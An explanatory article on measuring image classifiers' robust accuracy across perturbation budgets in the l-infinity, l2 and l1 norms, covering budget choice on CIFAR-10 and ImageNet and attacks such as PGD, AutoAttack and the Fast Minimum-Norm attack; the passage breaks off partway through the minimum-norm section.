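# Reading robust accuracy across perturbation budgets in the l-infinity, l2 and l1 norms

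## What an accuracy-versus-budget curve records

An image classifier is a program that gives an image one label from a fixed list, such as "automobile", "truck" or "frog". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of arithmetic steps using many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts the parameters until the network correctly labels most of a large set of example images. Researchers then test the trained network, or model, on images that weren't used in training. The share it labels correctly is its clean accuracy, "clean" because nobody has tampered with the images.

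Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 values per image. Image files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide them by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255.

A network with high clean accuracy can still mislabel images that someone has deliberately altered. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) took a photograph that a CIFAR-10 network with 91% clean accuracy labelled "automobile", and altered it until the label became "truck". They changed each of the photograph's 3,072 values by at most 3 steps out of 255. The change that an attacker adds to the pixel values is called a perturbation, and it is adversarial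 if it makes the model give a wrong label.

### Norms, budgets and threat models

The digital attacker considered here edits pixel values directly. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign or changes the lighting in front of a camera has far less control over the values that reach the model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that research on adversarial examples commonly assumes direct access to the pixels, often without stating it. The only physical limit on the digital attacker is that every pixel value must stay between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

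A norm measures the size of a perturbation. Suppose an image has only four values and an attacker changes them by +0.1, −0.2, 0 and +0.2. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change, here 0.2. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, here √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, here 0.5. On a real image, the choice of norm affects what the attack looks like. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) reports that attacks under l2 and l-infinity limits normally change all the pixels slightly, which looks like faint blurring, while l1 attacks change a few pixels a lot, which looks something like salt-and-pepper noise.

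The budget, written epsilon (ε), is the largest perturbation size that the attacker may use in a given norm. For CIFAR-10, the usual reference budgets are 8/255 in l-infinity, 0.5 in l2 and 12 in l1. The three norms measure size on different scales. Shifting all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 uses the entire l-infinity budget, but the same perturbation has an l1 size of about 96, eight times the l1 budget.

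A norm and a budget together specify what the attacker may do, which is one part of a threat model. As Carlini and colleagues define it, a full threat model also covers what the attacker wants and knows. For the curves discussed here, any wrong label counts as success, and the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. Assuming full knowledge is deliberately pessimistic, because a model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold.

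Norm-based threat models only crudely approximate real attackers, as most people who use them admit. Carlini and colleagues call them "highly limited" but argue that the definition is precise enough to test, and that a model which fails against such small perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, add that no norm can match human perception exactly, because whether a person notices a change depends on the image being changed.

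The most common defence is adversarial training. All training works by lowering a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low score. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the adversarial version as one problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

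The inner problem is an attack that finds the perturbation δ, within the training budget, that most raises the loss L for an image x with true label y. The outer problem is to adjust the parameters θ to reduce the average loss on these attacked images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on a quick approximation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave one that takes very little compute. It determines whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, then moves every value by the full budget in that direction. Mądry and colleagues instead took seven smaller steps of 2/255 each, staying within 8/255 of the original image. Their CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack at 8/255, while ordinary training gave the same architecture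 95.2% on clean images. Robust accuracy has since risen; when Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, attacked 20 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, the two best kept about 68%.

### From distances to a curve

Figures such as 45.8% and 68% are robust accuracies: the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. A more useful way to write the same quantity starts from the individual image. For each image there is a smallest adversarial distance d, the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify it. If the model already gets the image wrong, d is zero. When d is larger than the budget, no permitted perturbation works and the image survives. When d is equal to the budget or smaller, at least one permitted perturbation works and the image is lost. Robust accuracy over N test images is therefore

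$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,d_i > \varepsilon\,]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Scionis and colleagues use this form of the definition. Plotting ρ against ε, for one model and one norm, gives the accuracy-versus-budget curve.

The formula depends on the model only through the list of distances. The curve is one minus the cumulative distribution of those distances. For example, suppose ten images have l-infinity distances of 0, 1, 3, 5, 6, 9, 9, 10, 12 and 20, in units of 1/255.

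| Budget (units of 1/255) | Images with a larger distance | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 90% |
| 4 | 7 | 70% |
| 8 | 5 | 50% |
| 9 | 3 | 30% |
| 12 | 1 | 10% |
| 16 | 1 | 10% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% |

At budget 0 the attacker cannot change the images, so the curve starts at clean accuracy, which is 90% here because the model misclassifies one of the ten images. The curve can only stay level or fall as the budget grows, since every perturbation that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. For any working classifier it eventually reaches zero, because a large enough budget lets the attacker replace each image with one of a different class.

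The drop in accuracy between two budgets is the share of images whose distances lie between them. This model's accuracy falls by 40 percentage points from 8 to 12 because four of the ten images have distances of 9, 9, 10 and 12. The curve is flat between 12 and 20 because no image has its distance there. A steep stretch means that many images have their nearest misclassification at about that distance, and the model need not undergo any change at that budget. With ten images, the curve falls in steps of at least 10 points. Scionis and colleagues use 1,000 images per model, so a single image moves the curve by 0.1 points and the plot looks smooth.

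Bastani and colleagues tested the network that confused the automobile with a truck and found a label-changing perturbation of at most 20/255 for 61.5% of its test images. The average distance among those images was only 2.82/255, so a curve drawn from these distances would show much of its drop at the smallest budgets. The network's true robustness may be even lower, because the search covered only a limited region around each image and could miss closer mistakes.

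A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest distance, because a smaller perturbation than the one it found may exist. Measured distances are therefore correct or too large, so every measured curve lies on or above the true one. If an attack on the fifth image in the example missed the perturbation at 6 and found one only at 11, measured accuracy at budget 8 would be 60% instead of 50%.

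### What a single number leaves out

The curve gives two common summaries, its height at a reference budget and the average smallest distance. Carlini and colleagues list the second among the usual definitions of robustness. It equals the area under the curve because each of the N images adds a horizontal strip of height 1/N that runs from zero to that image's distance, and the stacked strips fill the area exactly. For the ten images, the distances sum to 75, so the average is 7.5.

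Two models can match on both summaries and still behave quite differently. A second model with distances 0, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9 and 9 has the same clean accuracy as the first (90%), the same accuracy at budget 8 (50%) and the same average distance (7.5). Yet its accuracy is 90% at budget 4, compared with 70% for the first model, and 0% at budget 9, compared with 30%. The second model is therefore the better choice for someone worried about barely visible changes, but not for someone worried about larger ones.

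Some papers plot error instead of accuracy. Göpfert and colleagues plot robust error, the share of images for which some perturbation within the budget produces a wrong label. Robust error is one minus robust accuracy, so for the first model it starts at 10% and rises to 50% at budget 8. They also define the margin curve, which counts any change from the label the model gave the clean image, whether or not that label was right. This curve starts at zero whatever the clean accuracy, so it is not interchangeable with robust error. Attack success rate can also mislead. For attacks that aim at any wrong label, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) computes it only over images that the model classified correctly before the attack. In the ten-image example, an attack at budget 8 that finds every available mistake succeeds on 4 of those 9 images, or 44%, although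 robust accuracy is 50%. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times the share of these attacks that failed, which here is 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5.

### Where the curve came from

The practice of testing classifiers against increasingly strong attacks comes from computer security. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli proposed that designers of spam filters, biometric systems and intrusion detectors should simulate attacks before deployment and measure how much performance degrades. Biggio and Roli later called the plot of these measurements a "security evaluation curve". They illustrated it with two hypothetical classifiers, and the one that was more accurate without an attack lost its lead as the attack grew stronger. Early work on neural networks contains similar plots. Bastani and colleagues plotted the number of test images whose estimated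 distance to an adversarial example was at most ε, and Mądry and colleagues plotted the accuracy of their adversarially trained models over a range of l-infinity and l2 budgets.

In 2019 several groups argued for routinely reading the whole curve. Göpfert and colleagues formally defined it for any norm, because fixing one budget and one norm involves two "somewhat arbitrary" choices. Carlini and colleagues put it on their checklist for anyone who proposes a defence, mainly to catch faulty attacks. Dong and colleagues made it a main measure in their comparison of 16 models, because accuracy at a few chosen budgets may not capture a model's full behaviour. But Scionis and colleagues observe that RobustBench, a widely used public ranking of robust models, still orders its entries by robust accuracy at a single budget.

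## Choosing the norms and the range of budgets

To plot a full curve, an evaluator has to choose which norms to test, what range of budgets to cover in each norm, and which budgets to test within that range. The differences between models are hidden if every budget is so small that all the models look robust, or so large that they all score near zero. Most evaluators start from the reference budgets and add smaller and larger ones.

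### Where the reference budgets come from

Scionis and colleagues list the standard budgets for AutoAttack, the fixed series of four attacks behind the RobustBench ranking:

| Dataset | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 3.0 | 40 |

ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Models usually receive them at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values per image.

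These numbers are conventions. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, say that they took their l-infinity and l2 budgets from earlier literature, and that such budgets are meant to leave every image's true label unchanged. This aim explains why a budget should be small, but not why it should be 8/255 instead of 6/255 or 10/255. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, knew of no published reasons for the customary values.

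Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 in 2017. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) trained what they describe as the first CIFAR-10 model robust to all three norms at once, with budgets of 0.03 in l-infinity, 0.5 in l2 and 12 in l1. Earlier work by Tramèr and Boneh had used smaller budgets for CIFAR-10, 4/255 in l-infinity and 2000/255 (about 7.84) in l1, and had not included l2. The l-infinity budget of 0.03 is slightly less than 8/255, which is about 0.0314. In an image stored as whole numbers, 0.03 allows each value to change by at most 7 steps instead of 8, so results at the two budgets aren't quite interchangeable.

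The ImageNet budgets are less settled. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, used 4/255 for l-infinity, 2 for l2 and 255 for l1. Their l1 budget is more than six times the 40 in the table, and this difference greatly affects the result. Scionis and colleagues measured about 7% robust accuracy at 40 for an ImageNet network that Engstrom and colleagues had trained against l-infinity attacks. Croce and Hein measured 0.0% at 255 for an l-infinity network from the same group.

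### What the budgets allow in pixels

A grey level is one step of 1/255 in a single value. The table below converts the CIFAR-10 budgets into grey levels, first for an attacker who spreads the change evenly over all 3,072 values and then for one who concentrates it. The last three columns give the largest size a perturbation within each budget can reach in each norm while keeping values between 0 and 1.

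| Budget | Spread evenly | Concentrated | Greatest l-infinity size | Greatest l2 size | Greatest l1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity 8/255 | 8 levels per value | still 8 levels per value | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| l2 0.5 | 2.3 levels per value | one value by 127 levels | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| l1 12 | about 1 level per value | 12 values from 0 to 1 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

If each of an image's d values changes by the same amount a, the l2 size of the perturbation is a√d and the l1 size is ad. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.4. Spread evenly, an l2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of 0.5/55.4, or about 0.009 per value, which is 2.3 grey levels. An l1 budget of 12 allows a total of 3,060 steps of one grey level, just under one per value.

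The same arithmetic shows why budgets don't carry over between image sizes. An ImageNet input has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so an evenly spread change of one level has the same l-infinity size on both, but seven times the l2 size and 49 times the l1 size on ImageNet. At that scale, the CIFAR-10 budgets of 0.5 in l2 and 12 in l1 would become 3.5 and 588. The usual ImageNet l2 budget of 3.0 is close to the scaled value, but the l1 budget of 40 is far below it, so an l1 score at the reference budget describes a much more restricted attacker on ImageNet. An l1 budget of 12 is enough to fully switch 0.39% of the values in a CIFAR-10 image, while a budget of 40 is enough for only 0.027% of those in an ImageNet input.

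Some papers also state budgets on the 0 to 255 scale. An l2 budget of 4,800 on that scale is 18.8 on the scale used here, so a comparison is meaningless without dividing by 255.

### When one budget covers another

The set of all perturbations within a budget is called a ball. Testing two norms would be wasteful if one ball lay entirely inside the other, because a model that withstood everything in the larger ball would automatically withstand everything in the smaller one. For any perturbation δ with d values,

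$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2 \le d\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

so the l-infinity ball at 8/255 fits inside an l2 ball only if the l2 budget is at least 1.74, and inside an l1 ball only if the l1 budget is at least 96.4. The reference budgets of 0.5 and 12 are well short of that. The other pairs fail too, as the conversion table shows: in each of its last three columns, the two entries from the other norms exceed the budget of the norm in question. None of the three reference balls contains another.

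At larger budgets, a ball in one norm can contain a ball in another. An l2 budget of 1.75 covers every l-infinity perturbation at 8/255, and an l1 budget of 28 covers every l2 perturbation at 0.5. A model's true robust accuracy at l2 1.75 therefore cannot exceed its true robust accuracy at l-infinity 8/255. If the measured accuracy is higher at l2 1.75, the l2 attack has missed some adversarial perturbations.

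Robustness in two norms does not always make testing in the third redundant. A model that withstands every perturbation within l-infinity 8/255 and within l1 12 is guaranteed to withstand l2 perturbations only up to about 0.22, as Croce and Hein calculate. This is well below the l2 reference budget of 0.5. The smallest perturbation in l2 that lies outside both balls has one value just over 8/255 and spreads the rest of the l1 budget over the other 3,071 values.

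The guarantee is stronger for a linear classifier, which scores classes by weighted sums of the pixel values. If two perturbations both leave its label unchanged, so does any mixture of them. A linear classifier that is robust in both balls is therefore robust to all mixtures of their members. The largest l2 ball that fits inside this region has a radius of about √(12 × 8/255), or 0.6, so the l2 test at 0.5 would be redundant. This guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, but Croce and Hein conjectured that something similar holds approximately. A network they trained only on l1 and l-infinity attacks kept 66.4% accuracy at l2 0.5, compared with 68.7% for the same architecture trained on l2 attacks. The same argument explains their unusual ImageNet budgets, since √(255 × 4/255) is exactly 2. This is one of the few cases in which a budget was derived from others rather than inherited. But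 the argument concerns models trained on both l1 and l-infinity attacks, so the l2 curve is still worth measuring for an unfamiliar model.

### How far the data let a budget go

The distance between images of different classes limits how large a budget makes sense. Risse and colleagues reported the smallest such distance in each dataset. Among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, it was 0.27 in l-infinity, 3.61 in l2 and 130.77 in l1. A classifier must start trading accuracy against robustness when the budget reaches half this distance. Risse and colleagues placed that point at about the full distance, where an attacker can turn one image into the other.

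Take two images x and x′ with different true labels, a distance D apart, and consider the image halfway between them:

$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}(x+x'), \qquad \|m-x\| = \|m-x'\| = \tfrac{D}{2}$$

The midpoint m is a valid image, since averaging two values between 0 and 1 gives another value between 0 and 1. Once the budget reaches D/2, an attacker can change either original into m. The classifier gives m a single label, which is wrong for at least one of the two originals, so no classifier can be robust on both.

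If the budget is less than D/2, half the smallest distance between images of different classes, a classifier can label every perturbed image in the collection correctly. It can do this by giving each input the label of the closest image in the collection, because a perturbed image is always closer to its original than to any image of another class. This classifier would be useless on new photographs, but it shows that D/2 is the exact threshold at which mistakes become unavoidable for a given collection.

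| | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance between classes, CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 3.61 | 130.77 |
| Half that distance | 0.135 (about 34/255) | 1.80 | 65.4 |
| Half the distance as a multiple of the reference budget | 4.3 | 3.6 | 5.4 |

Perfect robust accuracy is therefore possible in principle at all three reference budgets, so overlap between the images does not force the errors that models make there. Just above the half-distance, only the closest pair rules out perfect accuracy. The highest possible accuracy then falls gradually as the budget reaches the midpoints of more pairs, and this decline begins well below the budgets at which accuracy must fall to chance. Adding images to the collection can only reduce the smallest distance or leave it unchanged.

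The limit varies widely between datasets. For a collection of German traffic signs, Risse and colleagues found a smallest l-infinity distance of 0.07, so the conflict starts at about 9/255. An evaluator who reused the CIFAR-10 grid would reach it just past 8/255. For MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the smallest distance was 0.88, so the limit is half that, 0.44. Risse and colleagues therefore considered robustness at 0.3 a reasonable expectation for MNIST.

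### Perturbations that change the true label

Distances between existing images give too generous a limit, because an attacker can also create a new image that people would clearly assign to another class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to create such images from MNIST digits. For each of 100 digits, their program slightly shifted and rotated digits of other classes to find the closest match, then altered the original towards it within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% agreed on a new one.

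| l-infinity budget on MNIST | Label changed, automated | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Both budgets are below the half-distance of 0.44. So even the 0.3 that looked reasonable from the distances is too large for some digits.

This affects how to read the curve, because robust accuracy always uses the original label. If a perturbation turns a 3 into something people read as a 5, a model that still predicts 3 counts as correct. Tramèr and colleagues call an input like this, where the true label changes but the model's prediction does not, an invariance-based adversarial example. They tested a model for which Zhang and colleagues had proved at least 87% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4. On hand-altered digits, its predictions matched the human labels only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the budget was large enough to change the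 digits' true labels.

There is less evidence for colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Sharif and colleagues in which l-infinity perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people who labelled CIFAR-10 images, and work by Tsipras and colleagues in which 32/255 was enough to move an image meaningfully towards another class. On ImageNet, Co and colleagues made a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain print with 16/255. These results show that a label can change at such budgets, but smaller budgets may be enough for some images.

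A better choice of budget cannot fully solve the problem either. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a perturbation of l2 size 19. Random noise of the same size on the same photograph was imperceptible. A model should change its answer for the pineapple and keep it for the noise, but no limit on l2 size can separate the two perturbations. They also prove that constructing a distance without this defect is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because anyone with such a distance could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

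Converting 25/255 into the other norms doesn't produce useful limits. A perturbation that changes every value by 25/255 has an l2 size of 5.4 and an l1 size of 301, both larger than the smallest distances between classes in those norms. Half the smallest distance between classes is therefore the tighter limit for l2 and l1 on CIFAR-10, although true labels may change at smaller budgets.

### Spacing the budgets

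Between zero and the upper limit, an evaluator needs to test enough budgets to see where accuracy drops. In the ten-image example from the previous section, budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 (in units of 1/255) give accuracies of 80%, 80%, 70%, 50% and 10%. Accuracy falls most between 8 and 16, but three of the four images lost there have distances of 9, 9 and 10. A reader who joined the points with a straight line would expect about 40% accuracy at a budget of 10, where the true figure is 20%. Many papers give even less detail. Of 22 publications on adversarial robustness that Risse and colleagues surveyed from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results at only one budget.

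The simplest grid uses fixed multiples of the reference budget, such as a half, one and two. Everyone can use the same points, which makes results from different models directly comparable. Anyone who also compares norms at equal multiples assumes that the reference budgets are equally demanding, but current evidence suggests they are not. When Croce and Hein trained the same small architecture separately for each norm at its reference budget, it reached a robust accuracy of 48.1% in l-infinity, 68.7% in l2 and 59.5% in l1. A much larger architecture gave the same order, with 65.6%, 81.7% and 70.2%, though for l1 they adapted an existing l-infinity model instead of training from scratch. By this measure, the l2 reference budget of 0.5 is the mildest of the three, and twice the reference budget is less severe in l2 than in l-infinity.

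Choosing budgets at percentiles of the measured distances puts more points where robust accuracy falls steeply. Scionis and colleagues reconstructed AutoAttack's curves this way. For each model, they took nine percentiles of the distances that their own attacks had found, added the reference budget, ran AutoAttack at all ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. But the method needs reasonably accurate distances first, and a weak attack that overestimates them will make the budgets too large. Each model also gets its own budgets, so comparing two models requires interpolating or rerunning the attacks. An evaluator should also leave out images that the model misclassifies without any perturbation, or some of the budgets may be zero.

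A more ambitious approach is to calibrate the budgets by the attacks' effects. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) proposes two rules for choosing a range that is comparable across attacks. At the smallest budget, an adversarially trained model under attack should be about as accurate as an ordinary model is on clean images. At the largest, the attack should substantially reduce the accuracy of adversarially trained models or confuse people. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the resulting ranges are 1/255 to 32/255 in l-infinity, about 0.6 to 19 in l2 and 37.5 to 2,400 in l1, with the budget doubling at each step. The customary ImageNet l1 budget of 40 is near the bottom of the l1 range, whereas 4/255 is two doublings above the bottom in l-infinity. The attacks had to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder than producing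 any wrong label, so the ranges are probably higher than ordinary evaluations need.

Doubling has its own assumption, namely that attack strength grows with the budget in a similar way for every attack. Kang and colleagues warned that it may not. Their follow-up, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, replaced the judgement with a procedure:

1. Find the largest budget at which an adversarially trained model still roughly matches ordinary clean accuracy (within 3 points of 87% on the ImageNet subset). This is the minimum.
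2. Find the smallest budget that pushes an adversarially trained model below 25% accuracy or produces images that confuse people. This is the maximum.
3. Double the budget from the minimum to the maximum, and at each step record the best accuracy that adversarial training against this attack achieves.
4. Keep the six budgets whose accuracies are closest, in total absolute difference, to those of the l-infinity attack at its own six budgets.

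Each of the six points then represents a similar level of difficulty in every norm. This method requires a large set of adversarially trained models, and the resulting budgets depend on the models' architecture and on how well training works in each norm. A weak attack can also ruin the calibration. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on l1 attacks at a budget of 12. It kept 69.1% accuracy under the kind of attack used in training, but 7.9% under their full set of l1 attacks. Calibrating with the first number would have classed 12 as a mild budget and shifted the whole l1 grid to larger budgets.

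### A grid for CIFAR-10

A shared grid of multiples of the reference budget is practical for most comparisons, as long as equal multiples are not assumed to be equally difficult. The grid below is denser around the reference budget, where results can be checked against published ones, and stops just short of half the smallest distance between classes.

| Multiple of the reference budget | l-infinity | l2 | l1 |
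|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 1/255 | 0.0625 | 1.5 |
| 1/4 | 2/255 | 0.125 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 4/255 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 3/4 | 6/255 | 0.375 | 9 |
| 1 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 3/2 | 12/255 | 0.75 | 18 |
| 2 | 16/255 | 1.0 | 24 |
| 3 | 24/255 | 1.5 | 36 |
| Last point below the half-distance | 32/255 | 1.75 | 64 |

The l-infinity result at 32/255 needs caution because perturbations of that size can change the true label, but it still helps show whether the curve continues to fall. The l2 ball at the largest budget contains the whole l-infinity ball at 8/255, and the l1 ball at 36 contains the l2 ball at 0.5, so the grid allows two of the consistency checks that follow from containment.

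After a first run, wherever a model's accuracy drops by more than about 10 percentage points between neighbouring budgets, it makes sense to add a budget halfway between them and test every model there. The grid should also include each model's training budget and a point slightly above it, since Risse and colleagues saw some curves change slope near that budget. Models without adversarial training need extra small budgets. In Risse and colleagues' tests, a small CIFAR-10 network had 40% robust accuracy at 1/255 and 1% at 4/255, so nearly its whole curve lies below 4/255. Budgets of 0.25/255 and 0.5/255 would show more of the drop, but they only apply to an attacker who can submit unrounded pixel values, because a change of less than half a grey level disappears when the image is saved as whole numbers.

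## Running the attacks that produce the curve

After choosing the budgets, an evaluator has to find out which images survive at each one. A fixed-budget attack searches for a misclassification within one budget, so it has to run again for every point on the curve. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes each image's predicted label. The sizes of these perturbations give the whole curve, because robust accuracy at any budget is the fraction of images that need a perturbation larger than that budget.

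### Projected gradient descent

Most fixed-budget attacks are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used for adversarial training. PGD uses the gradient of the loss, a list with one number per pixel value that gives how fast the loss rises as that value increases. Each gradient takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to trace it back to the pixels. The attack works as follows:

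1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current image.
3. Take a step of size η in the direction that raises the loss fastest for the chosen norm.
4. If the perturbation now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest one that fits. This is the projection.
5. Clip every pixel value to the range from 0 to 1.
6. Stop if the model gives a wrong label. Otherwise return to step 2, until the allotted steps run out.

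In symbols, one round is

$$x^{(t+1)} = P\big(x^{(t)} + \eta\, s(g)\big)$$

where s turns the gradient into a step direction and P covers both the projection and the clipping. The norm determines what s and P do. The example steps below are for an image with four values, a gradient of (4, −2, 2, 1) and a step size of 0.1.

| Norm | Step direction | Example step | Projection onto the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
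| l-infinity | the sign of each gradient entry | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | cut every change back to at most ε |
| l2 | the gradient divided by its length | (0.08, −0.04, 0.04, 0.02) | shrink the whole perturbation to length ε |
| l1 | only the entry with the largest gradient | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | reduce all changes by the same amount, stopping at zero, until they sum to ε |

An l-infinity step can change every value in the image by the full step size, so it moves each one in the direction that raises the loss. An l1 step has a fixed total change to divide among the values, and the predicted increase in loss is greatest when the most sensitive value gets all of it. Changing one value at a time is very slow on an image with 3,072 values, so practical l1 attacks change a larger group of the most sensitive values at each step.

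The l1 projection is the least obvious of the three. Suppose the budget is 1 and the perturbation is (0.8, 0.5, −0.1, 0), which has an l1 size of 1.4. The projection shrinks each change by 0.15, or to zero if the change is smaller than that. The result is (0.65, 0.35, 0, 0), which has an l1 size of 1.

PGD uses most of its computation on the images it fails to break. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 robust models with up to 1,000 steps per image, a common recommendation. When the attack succeeded, it usually took only two or three steps. When it fails, it normally runs for all 1,000. But with a fixed step size, the perturbation often ends up cycling through the same few points on the edge of the l-infinity ball. Once it returns to an earlier point, it will keep repeating the same path, so the attack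 can stop without changing the result. Stopping early saved about 90% or more of the steps on eight of the models, but less than 2% on two others.

### From one budget to a curve

The simplest way to get a curve from PGD is to run it at each budget in turn, starting with the smallest. An image broken at one budget counts as broken at all larger ones, so it needs no further attacks. The ten images in the first section's example have l-infinity distances of 0, 1, 3, 5, 6, 9, 9, 10, 12 and 20 (in units of 1/255), and the CIFAR-10 grid has nine nonzero l-infinity budgets. Attacking all nine correctly classified images at every budget takes 81 runs, but dropping each image once it breaks reduces this to 44, if the attack always succeeds on images that can be broken at the given budget.

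Dong and colleagues instead used a binary search for each image. If the attack succeeds at a middle budget, the search continues among the smaller budgets, and if it fails, among the larger ones. On the same grid this takes at most four runs per image, or 36 in total. A single failure matters more here, though, because it sends the search to larger budgets even if a smaller adversarial perturbation exists.

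Carrying successes forward to larger budgets also corrects a common fault in raw fixed-budget results. PGD can break an image at 6/255 but fail at 8/255, because the search follows a different path under the larger budget. Without the correction, measured accuracy could rise with the budget, which is impossible for true robust accuracy. The uncorrected results are still worth keeping, because such rises are one sign of a failing attack.

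### AutoAttack

PGD needs a step size and a loss, and a poor choice of either can make a weak model look robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed these choices from the user. Their version of PGD, called Auto-PGD or APGD, adjusts its own step size during the run. AutoAttack combines it with two attacks that work differently:

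- APGD with cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
- APGD with a loss that compares the score of the true class with the highest other score, then divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this loss unchanged, so a model can't blunt the attack simply by producing very large scores.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that treats the boundary between two labels as locally flat and steps towards it.
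- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that raise the loss.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10%.

AutoAttack reports accuracy at one budget, and repeating it for others can take a lot of computation. Scionis and colleagues counted each forward or backward pass as one query. In l-infinity, AutoAttack used an average of 192 queries per image on a CIFAR-10 model whose accuracy it reduced to zero, and 6,691 on one that kept 67.8% accuracy. These figures imply nearly 10,000 queries for each image still classified correctly after the attack. At that rate, a curve with nine budgets and an average accuracy of 40% would take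 about 35,000 queries per test image.

Comparisons of APGD and plain PGD have produced conflicting results. Doldo and colleagues tested both in l-infinity on seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models (CIFAR-100 is a similar dataset with 100 classes). PGD with 500 steps found lower accuracy than APGD on five of them, and on one CIFAR-10 model it found 59.1% against APGD's 70.1%. But a much larger comparison of attacks, described below, ranked APGD above PGD in l-infinity. It also found that the same attack can perform very differently with different settings, which may explain the 11-point gap. An evaluator can run both attacks.

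### Minimum-norm attacks

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which is PGD with a radius that changes at every step. FMN uses the margin m, the score of the true class minus the highest other score, which is positive when the model classifies the input correctly and negative when it doesn't.

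1. Start from the original image and estimate how far away the nearest wrong label is. Use this distance as the radius.
2. Move the image in the direction that lowers the margin, project the perturbation onto the current radius, and clip the pixel values to between 0 and 1.
3. If the label is now wrong, save the perturbation if it is the smallest so far, and shrink the radius by a small fraction γ.
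4. If the label is still right and the attack has never succeeded on this image, estimate the distance again from the current point.
5. If the label is right but the attack succeeded earlier, expand the radius by the fraction γ.
6. Reduce γ and return to step 2, until the steps run out. The smallest saved perturbation gives the distance.

The estimate in steps 1 and 4 treats the margin as a linear function of the pixel values:

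$$\varepsilon = \|\delta\|_p + \frac{m}{\|\nabla m\|_q}$$

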